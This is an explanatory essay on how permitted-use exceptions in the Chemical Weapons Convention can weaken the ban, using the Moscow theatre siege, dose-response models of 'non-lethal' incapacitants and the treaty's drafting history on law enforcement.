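# How exceptions for permitted uses weaken weapons bans, and what this implies for limits on AI

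## How a weapons ban says what stays allowed

Most weapons treaties forbid a technology for some purposes and allow it for others, such as policing, defence or research. An exception, or carve-out, is a clause that leaves a use, a purpose, an actor or a type of system outside a prohibition. Without one, a ban on toxic chemicals would shut down the chemical industry. But an exception also makes it easier for a state to continue something close to what it gave up and argue that it has broken no rule. The best documented example of this problem comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1993 treaty, in force since 1997, that bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons.

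The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) lets police use tear gas on a crowd but bars soldiers from using it in battle. Tear gas is a riot control agent, meaning a chemical that is not on the treaty's control lists and whose irritant or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. According to *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, an explainer from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, states may hold such agents for domestic law enforcement if they declare which types they have, but an agent used as a "method of warfare" (for the military use of its toxic effects) counts as a chemical weapon.

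The battlefield half of the rule matters in Ukraine. According to witnesses, on 28 February 2025 border guards near the village of Mariivka shot at an approaching drone and found two gas grenades with the burning wreck. Two separate laboratories found the tear gas CS or its chemical traces in the grenades and in the soil beside them, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025). OPCW (2025) had already announced two such findings from the front line in the same region. Reuters noted that the inspectors had no mandate to assign blame for the first, though Ukraine and the United States accuse Russia of using tear gas to clear trenches. The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* describes drones dropping the grenades into dugouts to drive soldiers into the open. Used this way, the gas is an aid to other weapons, which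 is very different from using it to disperse a crowd.

The OPCW implements the convention. Every member state sits in its governing body, the Conference of the States Parties. An Executive Council of 41 states holds executive authority, and a Technical Secretariat carries out verification.

### What Article II counts as a chemical weapon

Article I of the CWC forbids chemical weapons "under any circumstances", even in retaliation for a chemical attack. What the ban covers therefore depends on how Article II defines chemical weapons, and three of that article's paragraphs have to be read together.

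Paragraph 1(a) of Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Paragraphs 1(b) and 1(c) add munitions, devices and equipment specifically designed to release such chemicals. Each of these counts as a chemical weapon "together or separately", so an empty shell designed for nerve gas is one too.

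Paragraph 2 defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose chemical effect on humans or animals can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm". Because the definition includes temporary incapacitation, a chemical that puts people to sleep for an hour is a toxic chemical in the same sense as sarin. A government that wants to keep one needs a permitted purpose, even if the victims recover.

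Paragraph 9, in the text that the OPCW publishes, has four of those:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on toxic effects as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The third item is mostly mundane, though it sounds alarming. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* gives fuels, lubricants and cleaners as examples. Mark Wheelis, in *Toxic Chemicals and Law Enforcement*, a presentation on behalf of an arms-control group, pointed out that the fourth item, law enforcement, is the only permitted purpose that allows the use of a chemical's toxic properties against people. States have long disagreed about how much it covers. In 2021 they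 voted to exclude one contested practice. Under the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, spraying people with chemicals that act mainly on the brain and nerves does not count as law enforcement.

Paragraph 1(a) also requires that "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so a permitted purpose is not enough by itself. The U.S. government illustrates the condition on types with the example of escaping prisoners. Catching them is law enforcement, but nerve gas is the wrong type of chemical to use. An editorial in *The CBW Conventions Bulletin*, *“Law Enforcement” and the CWC* (2002), applied the same condition to delivery devices. It argued that a government that stockpiled chemical shells for howitzers could hardly claim to be equipping its police.

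Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its types and quantities fit that purpose. Toxic chemicals are therefore prohibited by default, and anyone who holds one needs a reason for it to be exempt.

Riot control agents fit this scheme a little awkwardly. The OPCW's explainer calls them chemical weapons when an army uses them as a method of warfare, while the American analysis notes that the treaty defines them separately and has a separate prohibition for them in Article I(5). Under either reading, an army may not use them in battle.

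### Chlorine at a waterworks and at Kafr Zeita

Chlorine shows how the test runs. Suppose a city waterworks keeps cylinders of it to disinfect drinking water.

Chlorine is a toxic chemical under paragraph 2, which covers any chemical that can cause death or harm, regardless of its origin or production method. Chlorine injures the lungs until they fill with fluid. At this point in the analysis, the waterworks' chlorine is therefore presumed to be a weapon under the treaty.

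A waterworks that holds chlorine to disinfect water intends it for a peaceful purpose, which paragraph 9(a) permits. The type and quantity also fit that purpose, because chlorine is a normal disinfectant and a waterworks would be expected to hold a few weeks' supply in ordinary cylinders. The chlorine is therefore not a chemical weapon. If the same utility had put its chlorine into mortar rounds, or stockpiled a hundred times what its pumps could use, the stated purpose would no longer explain what it held.

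On 1 October 2016, two similar cylinders reportedly fell near a field hospital in Kafr Zeita, Syria. OPCW (2022) announced that a fact-finding mission had concluded that an industrial chlorine cylinder was used as a weapon there. The chemical was the same and still toxic, but releasing it on people near a hospital is not one of the purposes listed in paragraph 9. That made the chlorine a weapon under paragraph 1(a), even though the container was industrial and paragraph 1(b) covers only devices specifically designed to do harm.

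### Why the drafters chose purpose over a list

The CWC's three Schedules list chemicals, or families of chemicals, that require declarations and inspections. The strictest controls apply to Schedule 1, which covers known warfare agents and chemicals with almost no other use. But according to the annex that contains them, in a passage the OPCW reproduces in its guidance, the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", and chlorine is not on any of them.

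Chlorine's absence from the treaty's lists is the best argument for the drafters' choice. In *What is a chemical weapon?* on The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, Jean Pascal Zanders recalled in 2018 that no negotiator in the late 1980s and early 1990s expected anyone to use chlorine as a weapon again. By his account, it had last been used as one in the First World War. The world also makes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much to inspect. A treaty that banned only listed chemicals would therefore have left chlorine out, for reasons that seemed sound at the time, and the attack on Kafr Zeita would have involved no banned substance.

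The chemicals that can kill are often ones that industry needs, which is the problem of dual use. The other problem is that people can invent new chemicals, and a list covers a new compound only after somebody has noticed it and the parties have agreed to add it. According to the American analysis, the broad wording was meant to cover "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" that no permitted purpose can justify.

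Lists are still attractive because a chemist can check whether a sample is on a list, but not what it was intended for. The American analysis predicted that most states would look to the Schedules to decide what counts as a weapon. Zanders found that Russia did roughly this, stressing the Schedules over the general purpose criterion in its arguments about chlorine.

### Purpose-based and capability-based definitions

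The general purpose criterion is a purpose-based definition, under which the same object is banned or allowed depending on what someone intends to use it for. A capability-based definition covers an object because of what it can do, regardless of intent. The working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system in the UN talks is capability-based. It covers a weapon system that can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. States have held these talks since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework that works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

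The two approaches fail in different ways. A capability-based definition tends to cover too much. Applied to chemicals with no exceptions, it would ban the chlorine used in waterworks. Applied to delivery systems, it would ban every aircraft and artillery piece able to deliver a chemical weapon. Applied to autonomous weapons, it would ban a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles along with a drone that hunts people. It can also miss weapons that fall just below its threshold. If the test is whether a machine can attack without a human operator, a manufacturer can avoid the ban by adding a person who approves every target in half a second.

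A purpose-based definition avoids most of those problems, but it makes violations harder to prove. Intentions are hard to inspect and can change overnight while the stock stays the same. A holder with a plausible story can evade the definition. It can also cover more than anyone wanted, since a private poisoning has no permitted purpose either. American prosecutors once used the statute that implements the CWC to charge a woman who had smeared chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover such an ordinary crime.

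The CWC combines a capability test with a purpose test. Paragraph 2 defines toxic chemicals broadly, by the harm they "can cause", and paragraph 9 then exempts most of them based on their purpose. For munitions, the drafters added a design test. The ban covers only those "specifically designed" to do harm through toxic chemicals, so aircraft and artillery stay lawful.

### Four kinds of exception

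The exceptions in weapons bans differ in what they look at, and so in what an inspector would have to establish.

An exception by purpose, such as the four in paragraph 9, depends on what the holder intends to do. An exception by actor depends on who the holder is, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which denies nuclear weapons to most of its members but not to the five that had exploded one before 1967. An exception by type of system leaves out a class of object because of how it works or what it was designed for, as the CWC does with ordinary artillery. An exception by quantity retained lets a party keep a small amount of what is banned. For example, the CWC allows each state to run one small facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes such as medical research and developing protection against chemical weapons. It also excludes synthesis plants with a capacity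 below one tonne a year from its definition of a chemical weapons production facility, though anything they made for use as a weapon would still be unlawful.

Of these, quantity is probably the easiest to check, since inspectors can measure a stock or a plant's capacity. An actor is usually easy to identify. Identifying a type of system takes technical judgement, and clever design can blur the line between types. Purpose is the hardest to check, because inspectors have to infer it from circumstantial evidence such as amounts, packaging, training and who is in charge. Drafters can make this easier by combining purpose with another kind of limit. The rule on riot control agents joins a purpose (policing) to a type (unscheduled chemicals with short-lived effects) and adds a duty to declare each one. According to the 2002 editorial, other law enforcement chemicals carried neither the limit on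 effects nor the duty to declare, and the only ones specifically excluded were those in Schedule 1.

### Erosion, secret violation and withdrawal

Erosion here means that a ban is weakened by conduct its exceptions arguably allow. Bans also fail in two other ways, which need different remedies.

Some states violate a ban in secret instead of exploiting its exceptions. When Syria joined the CWC in 2013, it declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. In May 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at other sites, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, according to UN Geneva (2026). The Assad government hid these weapons because no exception made them lawful, so narrower drafting would not have stopped it. The remedies for secret violations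 are inspection and punishment. Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials* reports that the OPCW took away Syria's voting rights in 2021, after finding that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. Using tear gas in a Ukrainian trench is also a violation, not an erosion of the ban, whoever is responsible, because Article I(5) explicitly forbids it.

A state can also openly give up its obligation by withdrawing from the treaty. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, after giving the notice that the treaty requires, so it was clear that Lithuania no longer considered itself bound.

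A state can erode a weapons ban without hiding its actions or leaving the treaty. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in Moscow with a powerful chemical, later identified as an opioid related to fentanyl. Russia did not need to deny the operation or quit the CWC, because freeing hostages looks like law enforcement, which the CWC permits. The *Bulletin* editorial, written within weeks, raised concerns about the suspicion that spread before the chemical was identified, and about the long-standing interest of the American and other armed forces in the same class of compound. It called for states to declare such chemicals in advance, to prevent an "erosion of public and official confidence" and the revival of military programmes that secrecy might encourage.

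That was a warning about what might follow, and Moscow alone does not prove that the ban grew weaker. Plenty of conduct under an exception does a ban no harm. The waterworks, for example, relies on paragraph 9 every day. Conduct counts as erosion only if the exception at least arguably covers it and it also weakens the prohibition, for instance by leading other states to start similar programmes or stop objecting to them. The second condition is much harder to show than the first.

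## What "non-lethal" means and why dose decides it

Russian authorities argued that the fentanyl derivatives used in the Moscow operation were not lethal and that the CWC therefore did not prohibit them, according to the review article *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*. The treaty's text gives this argument little support, because it counts temporary incapacitation as a toxic effect alongside death. But the label "non-lethal" is politically useful, because a government can present a chemical as a police tool much more easily if nobody is supposed to die from it.

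More than a hundred hostages died in Moscow. Whether that was an accident or a likely result depends on how many people a disabling dose also kills.

### Non-lethal, less-lethal, incapacitating, calmative

"Non-lethal" is mainly a military term, and it has always allowed for some deaths. The Joint Non-Lethal Weapons Directorate, the American military office in charge of such weapons, set a goal that chemicals should disable 98% of the people targeted and kill fewer than 0.5%, as Klotz, Furmanski and Wheelis (2003) report in *Beware the Siren’s Song*. To show why such chemicals appeal to Pentagon officials, the Arms Control Association described a scenario in which troops entering Baghdad meet a crowd armed with stones, possibly with fighters among the civilians. The commander can shoot, charge with batons or use a chemical that temporarily disables everyone.

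"Less-lethal" and "less-than-lethal" are more accurate terms, since they mean only that a weapon causes fewer deaths than a gun would. American law enforcement agencies favour them. According to *Incapacitating Chemical Agents* (2010), an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report on a meeting of experts, the research arm of the U.S. Department of Justice asked for proposals on "Less Lethal Technologies" in 2007 and listed "calmatives" among its interests. "Less-lethal" also covers rubber bullets, electric stun weapons and some police drones.

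A "calmative" is a sedative or anaesthetic proposed as a weapon. The term understates the effect, since people exposed to one typically collapse and need medical care.

"Incapacitating agent" is the older military term. NATO's glossary uses it for a chemical whose disabling effects can last for hours or days and for which medical treatment is "not usually required". The ICRC pointed out that this definition is hard to reconcile with how doctors use anaesthetics. An anaesthetist works out a dose for one patient who has fasted, then monitors that patient's heart rate and blood oxygen and has the means to reverse the drug.

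Critics reject most of this vocabulary. Wheelis, who co-wrote *Beware the Siren's Song*, argued in his Issues in Science and Technology essay *“Nonlethal” Chemical Weapons* that nothing justifies calling these chemicals non-lethal or even less lethal. He preferred "chemical incapacitant". The ICRC puts "incapacitating chemical agents" in quotation marks because states have never agreed on a definition. Its second report under the same title (2013) found no technical line between "lethal" and "incapacitating" agents, and noted that some of the anaesthetics under consideration are as toxic as some chemical warfare agents.

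Here, "incapacitating chemical agent" means a chemical intended to disable people by acting on body systems such as the brain, rather than by irritating the senses. This definition specifies the user's intent but not what happens to the victims. Wheelis's own definition requires "very low lethality" under the conditions of use. He concluded that a chemical could meet his definition in a clinic but not in the field.

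### How tear gas got its reputation

Some of the benign image of incapacitants comes from irritants, which have long been used in combat and by police, as The Trench's *From irritant to tear-gas* describes. Irritants deserve part of that image. Tear gas hurts the eyes, nose and skin, so people run from it, which limits their dose. It also has a wide safety margin, the gap between the dose that disables and the dose that kills. The usual measure is the dose that kills half of those exposed divided by the dose that disables half. Klotz and colleagues give ratios from several hundred to more than 10,000 for common tear gases.

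Riot control agents have caused many deaths and permanent injuries, as Wheelis noted in the Issues in Science and Technology essay, although the United States did not regard them as toxic chemicals under the CWC. A mild chemical can also be part of a deadly operation. American officials justified tear gas in Vietnam as a way to spare civilians mixed in with fighters. Troops occasionally used it that way, but according to Wheelis they mostly used it to drive enemy soldiers out of cover and into gunfire, artillery and bombing. They spread thousands of tons of it between 1966 and 1969. The practice drew wide condemnation, and in 1975 President Ford limited the military to using riot control agents defensively, to save lives.

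### The Cold War search for something stronger

Tear gas is of limited use to an army because determined, well-trained soldiers can put up with it. From the late 1950s, Britain, the United States and Canada worked together to find chemicals that would stop such soldiers without killing them. John Walker of the British Foreign Office described the British part of this work at the ICRC's 2010 meeting, using files from the National Archives.

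In 1963 a British defence scientist described the ideal agent as one that left hostile people unable to attack or resist for a limited time "without permanently injuring them". The same year a Cabinet committee approved production if a suitable chemical could be found. British scientists tested 240 new compounds between August 1961 and December 1963. One field trial left some soldiers "inappropriately hilarious", according to the record. The only new agent Britain then brought into service was another tear gas.

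A British review in 1967 found that a chemical strong enough to overcome high morale usually worked by severely depressing the heart and circulation or the central nervous system, so it could easily kill. It also left victims helpless in dangerous surroundings. The only incapacitant that any state is known to have turned into a battlefield weapon was the American agent BZ, which the United States later withdrew because its effects were too unpredictable.

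According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, planners in the 1960s generally accepted a likely death rate of up to 2% for a weapon of this kind, and later military requirements ranged from 0.5% to 5%. The Center also observed that some reactions to the Moscow siege implied that 15% could be acceptable. So whether a weapon counts as "non-lethal" depends partly on a political decision about how many deaths a government will tolerate.

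### The argument of Klotz, Furmanski and Wheelis

Klotz and colleagues set out to show that a high death rate is what one should expect from these weapons, even if the chemical is safer than any known anaesthetic. Their model starts from the way drugs act, by binding to receptors, which are molecules in the body that respond to particular chemicals. They assume that one type of receptor causes incapacitation and a different type causes death. They also assume that the share of receptors bound roughly equals the share of people affected. The standard equation for binding at equilibrium then gives two curves:

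- share disabled = dose ÷ (dose + median disabling dose)
- share killed = dose ÷ (dose + median lethal dose)

The safety margin compares the midpoints of these two curves. But at the median disabling dose, half the hostage-takers would still be awake. A rescue team needs to disable almost all of them, including the most resistant. In this model, disabling 99% takes 99 times the median disabling dose.

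Suppose a drug has an exceptionally high safety margin of 1,000, so that its median disabling dose is 1 unit and its median lethal dose is 1,000 units. A dose of 99 units then kills 99 ÷ (99 + 1,000), or 9% of the people exposed. To meet the American goal of 98% disabled and 0.5% dead, the margin would have to be 9,751. According to the paper, known sedatives and anaesthetics have margins of about 5 to 10, and rarely above 20, when doctors use them to produce stupor or unconsciousness. Animal data are an unreliable guide, according to the same paper, because some drugs that look extremely safe in rats have very narrow margins in primates.

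They compare their result of roughly 10% with conventional weapons. Firearms kill about 35% of the people they wound or kill in combat, shells about 20% and grenades about 10%, while gas killed about 7% of its casualties in the First World War. The comparison helps show that the "non-lethal" label is misleading, but the percentages are based on different groups. The firearm figures count only people who were hit, while a gas released in a room reaches everyone there. A gas that kills 10% of the people in a full theatre could therefore kill more people than a gunfight with a much higher death rate per casualty.

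### A worked example with invented numbers

The receptor equation produces very gradual curves, which may overstate how much real people differ. A model with a steeper curve is a useful check. The numbers below are invented, have no units and describe no real chemical.

Suppose each person has a threshold, the dose at which the chemical disables them. Plot these thresholds on a log10 scale, where each step of 1 means a tenfold increase in dose, and assume that they form a bell curve (a normal distribution). A slope of 3 means that one standard deviation is a third of a step, or a factor of about 2.2 in dose. Assume that the thresholds for death form a bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The share of people affected is then

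share affected = Φ(3 × log10(dose ÷ median dose)),

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

If the median disabling dose is 1, the dose needed to disable 99% of people is about 6. That dose is 2.33 standard deviations above the median, which is 0.78 of a tenfold step (10^0.78 ≈ 6).

With a safety margin of 10, the median lethal dose is 10. A dose of 6 is 0.67 standard deviations below that and kills about one in four people. With a margin of 100, the same dose is 3.67 standard deviations below the median lethal dose and kills roughly one in 8,000.

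That second result would easily count as non-lethal by the American standard. But it assumes everyone receives the same dose. Suppose some people are close to where the gas comes in, or lie in it for longer, and receive five times as much. Their dose is 30, which is only 1.58 standard deviations below the lethal median, and about 6% of them die. For these people, the effective margin falls from 100 to 20. If they make up a tenth of the crowd, about 0.6% of the whole crowd dies, which misses the American goal.

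This table compares the two models, assuming an even dose that disables 99% of people and no medical treatment.

| Safety margin | Killed, bell curve with slope 3 | Killed, equation of Klotz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 91% |
| 20 | 6% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 9% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 1% |

### What the models leave out

The two models give very different results when the margin is large. With a slope of 3, a margin of about 35 would meet the American goal under ideal conditions, while the receptor model requires nearly 10,000. The paper's most quoted result, that even a chemical with a margin of 1,000 would kill about a tenth of the victims, therefore depends heavily on the shape of its curve. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the real curve could be steeper, for instance if a chemical has no effect until it has bound most of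 the receptors.

The choice of curve matters less for existing drugs, because at a margin of 10 or 20 both models give death rates far above 0.5%. The conclusion that known anaesthetics cannot serve as non-lethal weapons is therefore much more reliable than the paper's estimate for a hypothetical drug with a margin of 1,000.

According to the paper, most of the other simplifications probably make its model too optimistic. A weapon has to work quickly, and a dose large enough to act fast may be too high once the body has absorbed it. People who have collapsed keep breathing the chemical until someone carries them out. Users have a reason to release too much, because too little leaves an armed opponent awake. In a hostage rescue, the intended targets are likely to be young and fit, while the hostages may include children, old people and the sick. The OPCW's scientific advisers later raised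 similar concerns about aerosols.

The model may overstate deaths because it includes no treatment, and prompt care can save many people who would otherwise die. A future drug could also have a much wider safety margin than present ones. At the ICRC's 2010 meeting, some experts thought that advances in neuroscience might eventually make such a drug possible, while Wheelis said that an effective and acceptably safe weapon was not then feasible and might never be. The participants generally agreed that some decision makers might settle for an imperfect chemical anyway. Russian researchers made a similar point at a 2005 symposium, as quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They said that if an operation absolutely required 95% effectiveness, there was "no chance to eliminate hard consequences and fatalities", and they called this the cost of freeing hostages when no other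 solution remained.

### The Moscow theatre siege

On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow during a musical and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya. They held more than 900 people for three days, set explosives around the building and placed 18 suicide bombers among the hostages, according to *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights' judgment on a complaint by survivors and bereaved relatives.

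Early on 26 October Russian security forces released a gas into the main hall, and within about ten minutes most people there were unconscious. A special squad then stormed the building and shot most of the suicide bombers where they lay. Forty of the hostage-takers died.

Nobody has produced an exact count of the hostages or of the dead. Investigators counted 129 dead hostages by the end of 2002. In October 2003 prosecutors attributed 125 deaths to the rescue and five to the hostage-takers, and The Moscow Times (2011) gives a total of 130, including 10 children. Later medical articles also differ on how many people were in the building. *Fentanyl and its derivatives* puts the number at 979, of whom 125 died from the chemical, while *Wartime toxicology* gives about 131 deaths among 850 hostages. Klotz and colleagues, writing within months, used 127 deaths among 750. The death rate therefore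 ranges from 13% to 17%, depending on the source. The Court attributed the conflicting tolls mainly to differences in how authorities counted and to incomplete hospital and morgue records.

The death toll in Moscow fits the model of Klotz and colleagues less closely than they claimed. They wrote that Moscow was exactly what the model would lead one to expect, but their figure of 9% assumed a margin of 1,000, and they believed that the margin for this class of drug was very much smaller. With a margin of 20, their equation gives 83% deaths and the steeper bell curve gives 6%, so the real toll falls between the two. Moscow is an imperfect test of either because some hostages stayed awake and others received an antidote, but it supports the broader claim that a dose large enough to disable most of a crowd can kill a substantial part of it.

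The Russian government told the European Court of Human Rights that planners had based the dose on the resistance of an "average person" because they could not adjust it for both fit young fighters and weakened hostages. The dose was too high for some people and too low for others. More than a hundred hostages died, while some others stayed conscious and walked out.

### Secrecy and medical care

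The first official press statement after the assault did not mention gas. Four days after the assault, the health minister said the gas contained fentanyl derivatives, according to *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*. The security service, the FSB, confirmed this in general terms in 2003 but, citing national security, withheld the formula even from the criminal investigators.

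In 2012 a British defence laboratory reported finding two potent relatives of fentanyl, carfentanil and remifentanil, after testing clothing from two survivors and urine from a third, as *The risk of developing more potent fentanyl analogs* describes. Samples from three people are good evidence that these drugs were present, but they cannot establish the full recipe, which Russia has never published.

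The secrecy also affected the rescue. Planners had told hospitals to expect wounds from bullets and explosions. The city's rescue service had brought bulldozers and cranes in case the building collapsed, and its head testified that nobody had told him gas might be used. The security forces released the gas between about 5 and 5.30 a.m., but the mass evacuation did not start until about 7.

One paramedic told investigators that she rode in a city bus with 22 hostages and no equipment or drugs, that the driver stopped at every red light, and that she learned about the gas from a journalist on board. Some other medics said that nobody had sorted the living from the dead, and others said they could not tell who had already been injected with naloxone, the standard antidote to opioids. The hospital nearest the theatre had no naloxone. At another hospital, the chief emergency physician said that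 14 people died within half an hour and that only one more died after further supplies arrived.

Several senior doctors testified that knowing the exact formula would have made no difference, because the symptoms pointed to opioids and the treatment would have been the same. Many ambulance staff disagreed. Advance warning that hundreds of people would need help to breathe was probably more important than the formula, because it would have let enough medics bring the right equipment. By the government's count, 101 of the 778 hostages rescuers brought out were already dead, and only seven of the 656 people admitted to hospital died there. So most of the deaths occurred before anyone could give full treatment.

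### Finogenov v. Russia

In December 2011, the European Court of Human Rights judged the operation under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. It did not decide the separate dispute over whether the gas was lawful under the CWC.

Russian investigators denied that the gas had directly caused the deaths. They blamed a combination of stress, thirst, immobility, bad air, chronic illness and the gas. The Court rejected this explanation, finding it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages and states of health had died almost simultaneously, in the same place, from existing medical problems. None of them had died during three days of captivity under the same conditions. The Court concluded that the gas was a primary cause of many of the deaths.

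Even so, the Court found no violation in the decision to storm the theatre or to use the gas. The threat to the hostages was real and immediate, and the gas could make an explosion less likely. The Court considered the gas closer to a non-lethal incapacitating weapon than to a firearm, because the authorities had probably not meant it to kill. But it called the gas potentially fatal for a weakened person, and declined to assess the dose or to say whether the gas counted as "lethal force" or a "non-lethal weapon".

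The judges were stricter about the evacuation and medical care, which the authorities had had about two days to prepare, and found that Russia's handling of them violated the right to life. The Russian Federation's *Action report* (2013) on its compliance lists the failings the Court identified, including poor communication between services, a late start to the evacuation, and inadequate medical aid. The Court also found a violation because Russia had not effectively investigated the alleged negligence. It awarded individual applicants between 8,800 and 66,000 euros.

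The Court's reasoning connects the two findings. The applicants had argued that the gas was indiscriminate because it affected hostages and captors alike. The Court answered that the hostages still had "a high chance of survival", which depended on how well the authorities carried out the rescue. On this view, the danger of the weapon depends on the medical response as well as the chemical. A state that plans to use such a gas but leaves its medics unprepared weakens its own argument for calling it non-lethal.

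### Whether the gas saved lives

The defence of the operation rests on what would have happened without the gas. The Russian government said its explosives experts had considered three other scenarios and expected unavoidable deaths in all of them. Examiners later found explosives equivalent to about 76 kilograms of TNT, arranged so that a simultaneous blast would have killed or seriously injured most of the people in the hall. The examiners worked for the FSB, whose deputy head had commanded the operation, so they were hardly independent. But survivors and negotiators also described a serious threat, and the Court accepted that the threat was serious.

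Prosecutors put the number of hostages at 912. As a rough calculation, suppose an explosion would have killed 700 of them. The gas killed about 125, so it saved lives on balance if it reduced the chance of an explosion by more than about 18 percentage points. That threshold would be lower if an assault without gas would have led to a long gunfight among the hostages, or if better medical care had prevented some of the 125 deaths.

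Nobody knows how much the gas reduced that chance. Wheelis told the ICRC's meeting that the gas took at least several minutes to work, which gave the bombers ample time to detonate their explosives, and that their failure to do so remains unexplained. The Court acknowledged that some captors stayed awake for a while and suggested that they may have been disoriented or lacked clear orders. It still judged that the gas had helped, since most of the captors lost consciousness and no explosion followed.

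Even Wheelis, a firm opponent of these weapons, wrote in the Issues in Science and Technology essay that one could consider the rescue a success, because more than 80% of the hostages survived. He doubted that the tactic would work again, since the next hostage-takers would bring gas masks. According to *Fentanyl and its derivatives*, some of the hostage-takers in the theatre already had them.

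## What "law enforcement" means in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The European Court of Human Rights left open whether the CWC allowed the gas that Russian forces used in the Moscow theatre. The answer depends on Article II(9)(d), which permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". This is the only permitted purpose for which a state may use a chemical's toxic effects against people, and the convention does not define it.

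Eight years before the siege, the chemical weapons specialists Meselson and Perry Robinson (1994) asked what "law enforcement" covered: "Whose law? What law? Enforcement where? By whom?" Their paper, *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention*, warned that states could read the phrase differently in good faith and still do the treaty serious damage.

### The phrase word by word

"Law" most obviously means a country's own criminal law. If it also meant international law, a government could gas an invading army and claim to be enforcing the ban on aggression. David Fidler, an American professor of international law, rejected that argument in *The meaning of Moscow* (2005). He pointed out that states must settle legal disputes with each other peacefully, and that self-defence is a right to use force, which is different from enforcing a law.

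"Enforcement" has a technical meaning. A state may enforce its laws on its own territory, but on another state's territory it needs that state's consent. Abram Chayes, Matthew Meselson and R. Justin Smith applied this rule to toxic chemicals in proposed guidelines from June 1994, printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). Under the guidelines, police could not cross a border uninvited and use tear gas on a fugitive. For operations under UN authority, the UN would have to approve the chemicals specifically, and a general mandate to use "all necessary means" would not be enough.

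In the phrase "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes," the word "including" makes riot control one example of law enforcement. Police also arrest armed suspects, free hostages and restrain prisoners. Any rule limiting them to tear gas must therefore come from the Convention's provisions on chemicals.

"Domestic" comes after "including", so grammatically it describes only riot control. This leaves room to argue that some law enforcement abroad is lawful too. Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp, in a treaty commentary that Fidler quotes, noted that the wording could imply a non-domestic kind of riot control, though it would have to be an internationally accepted form of law enforcement. Fidler thought the example of domestic riot control pointed mainly to policing at home.

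The word "purposes" brings in the general purpose criterion, which requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with a permitted purpose. But the phrase does not specify which chemicals are permitted. The only explicit limit is in an annex, which restricts Schedule 1 chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes and so rules out their use by police.

### Vietnam and Executive Order 11850

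The wording grew out of an older dispute about tear gas. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". Most states that took a position thought this included tear gas, but the United States disagreed. In 1969, while American troops were widely using tear gas in Vietnam, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution supporting the majority view (Kastan, 2012, *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Riot Control Agents*).

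According to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), the United States had given up the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons, but not of riot control agents or herbicides.

The administration sent the Geneva Protocol to the Senate in August 1970. The Foreign Relations Committee held it back for more than four years, because its members were uneasy about the exemption for tear gas and herbicides. They eventually reached a compromise in which the administration kept its legal view but restricted what soldiers could do. Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, ruled out being the first to use such agents in a war, with an exception for "defensive military modes to save lives". The order has four examples:

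- controlling riots in areas under direct American military control, including riots by prisoners of war;
- responding when an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack, if this can reduce civilian casualties;
- rescuing downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas;
- protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups.

The text released by the White House (1975) also requires the president's advance approval for any use in war. Fred Ikle, the head of the government's arms control agency, had told senators in December 1974 that the policy would rule out, for example, using tear gas to attack enemies in bunkers, caves or tunnels, as troops had done in Vietnam, or to suppress gunfire around helicopter landing zones.

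The United States therefore went into the CWC negotiations with a policy that was much stricter than its legal position.

### How negotiators arrived at the wording

In April 1984 the United States proposed to exempt from the whole treaty any non-lethal chemical that a party used for "domestic law enforcement and riot control purposes". The exemption applied to the chemical rather than the use, so once a country's police used CS on rioters, its army could have used CS in battle without breaking the treaty. Australia proposed a similar exemption in March 1992.

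Other states wanted to allow only domestic policing. An editorial from that month, *What Policy for Disabling Chemicals?* (1992), described two intermediate options. Negotiators could also allow use in areas a state controlled, such as against rioting prisoners of war, or go further and allow a few uses elsewhere, such as rescuing aircrews. The editorial noted that Ford's order fell within these options. The United States was asking for a treaty that would give every other army more freedom than the order gave American forces.

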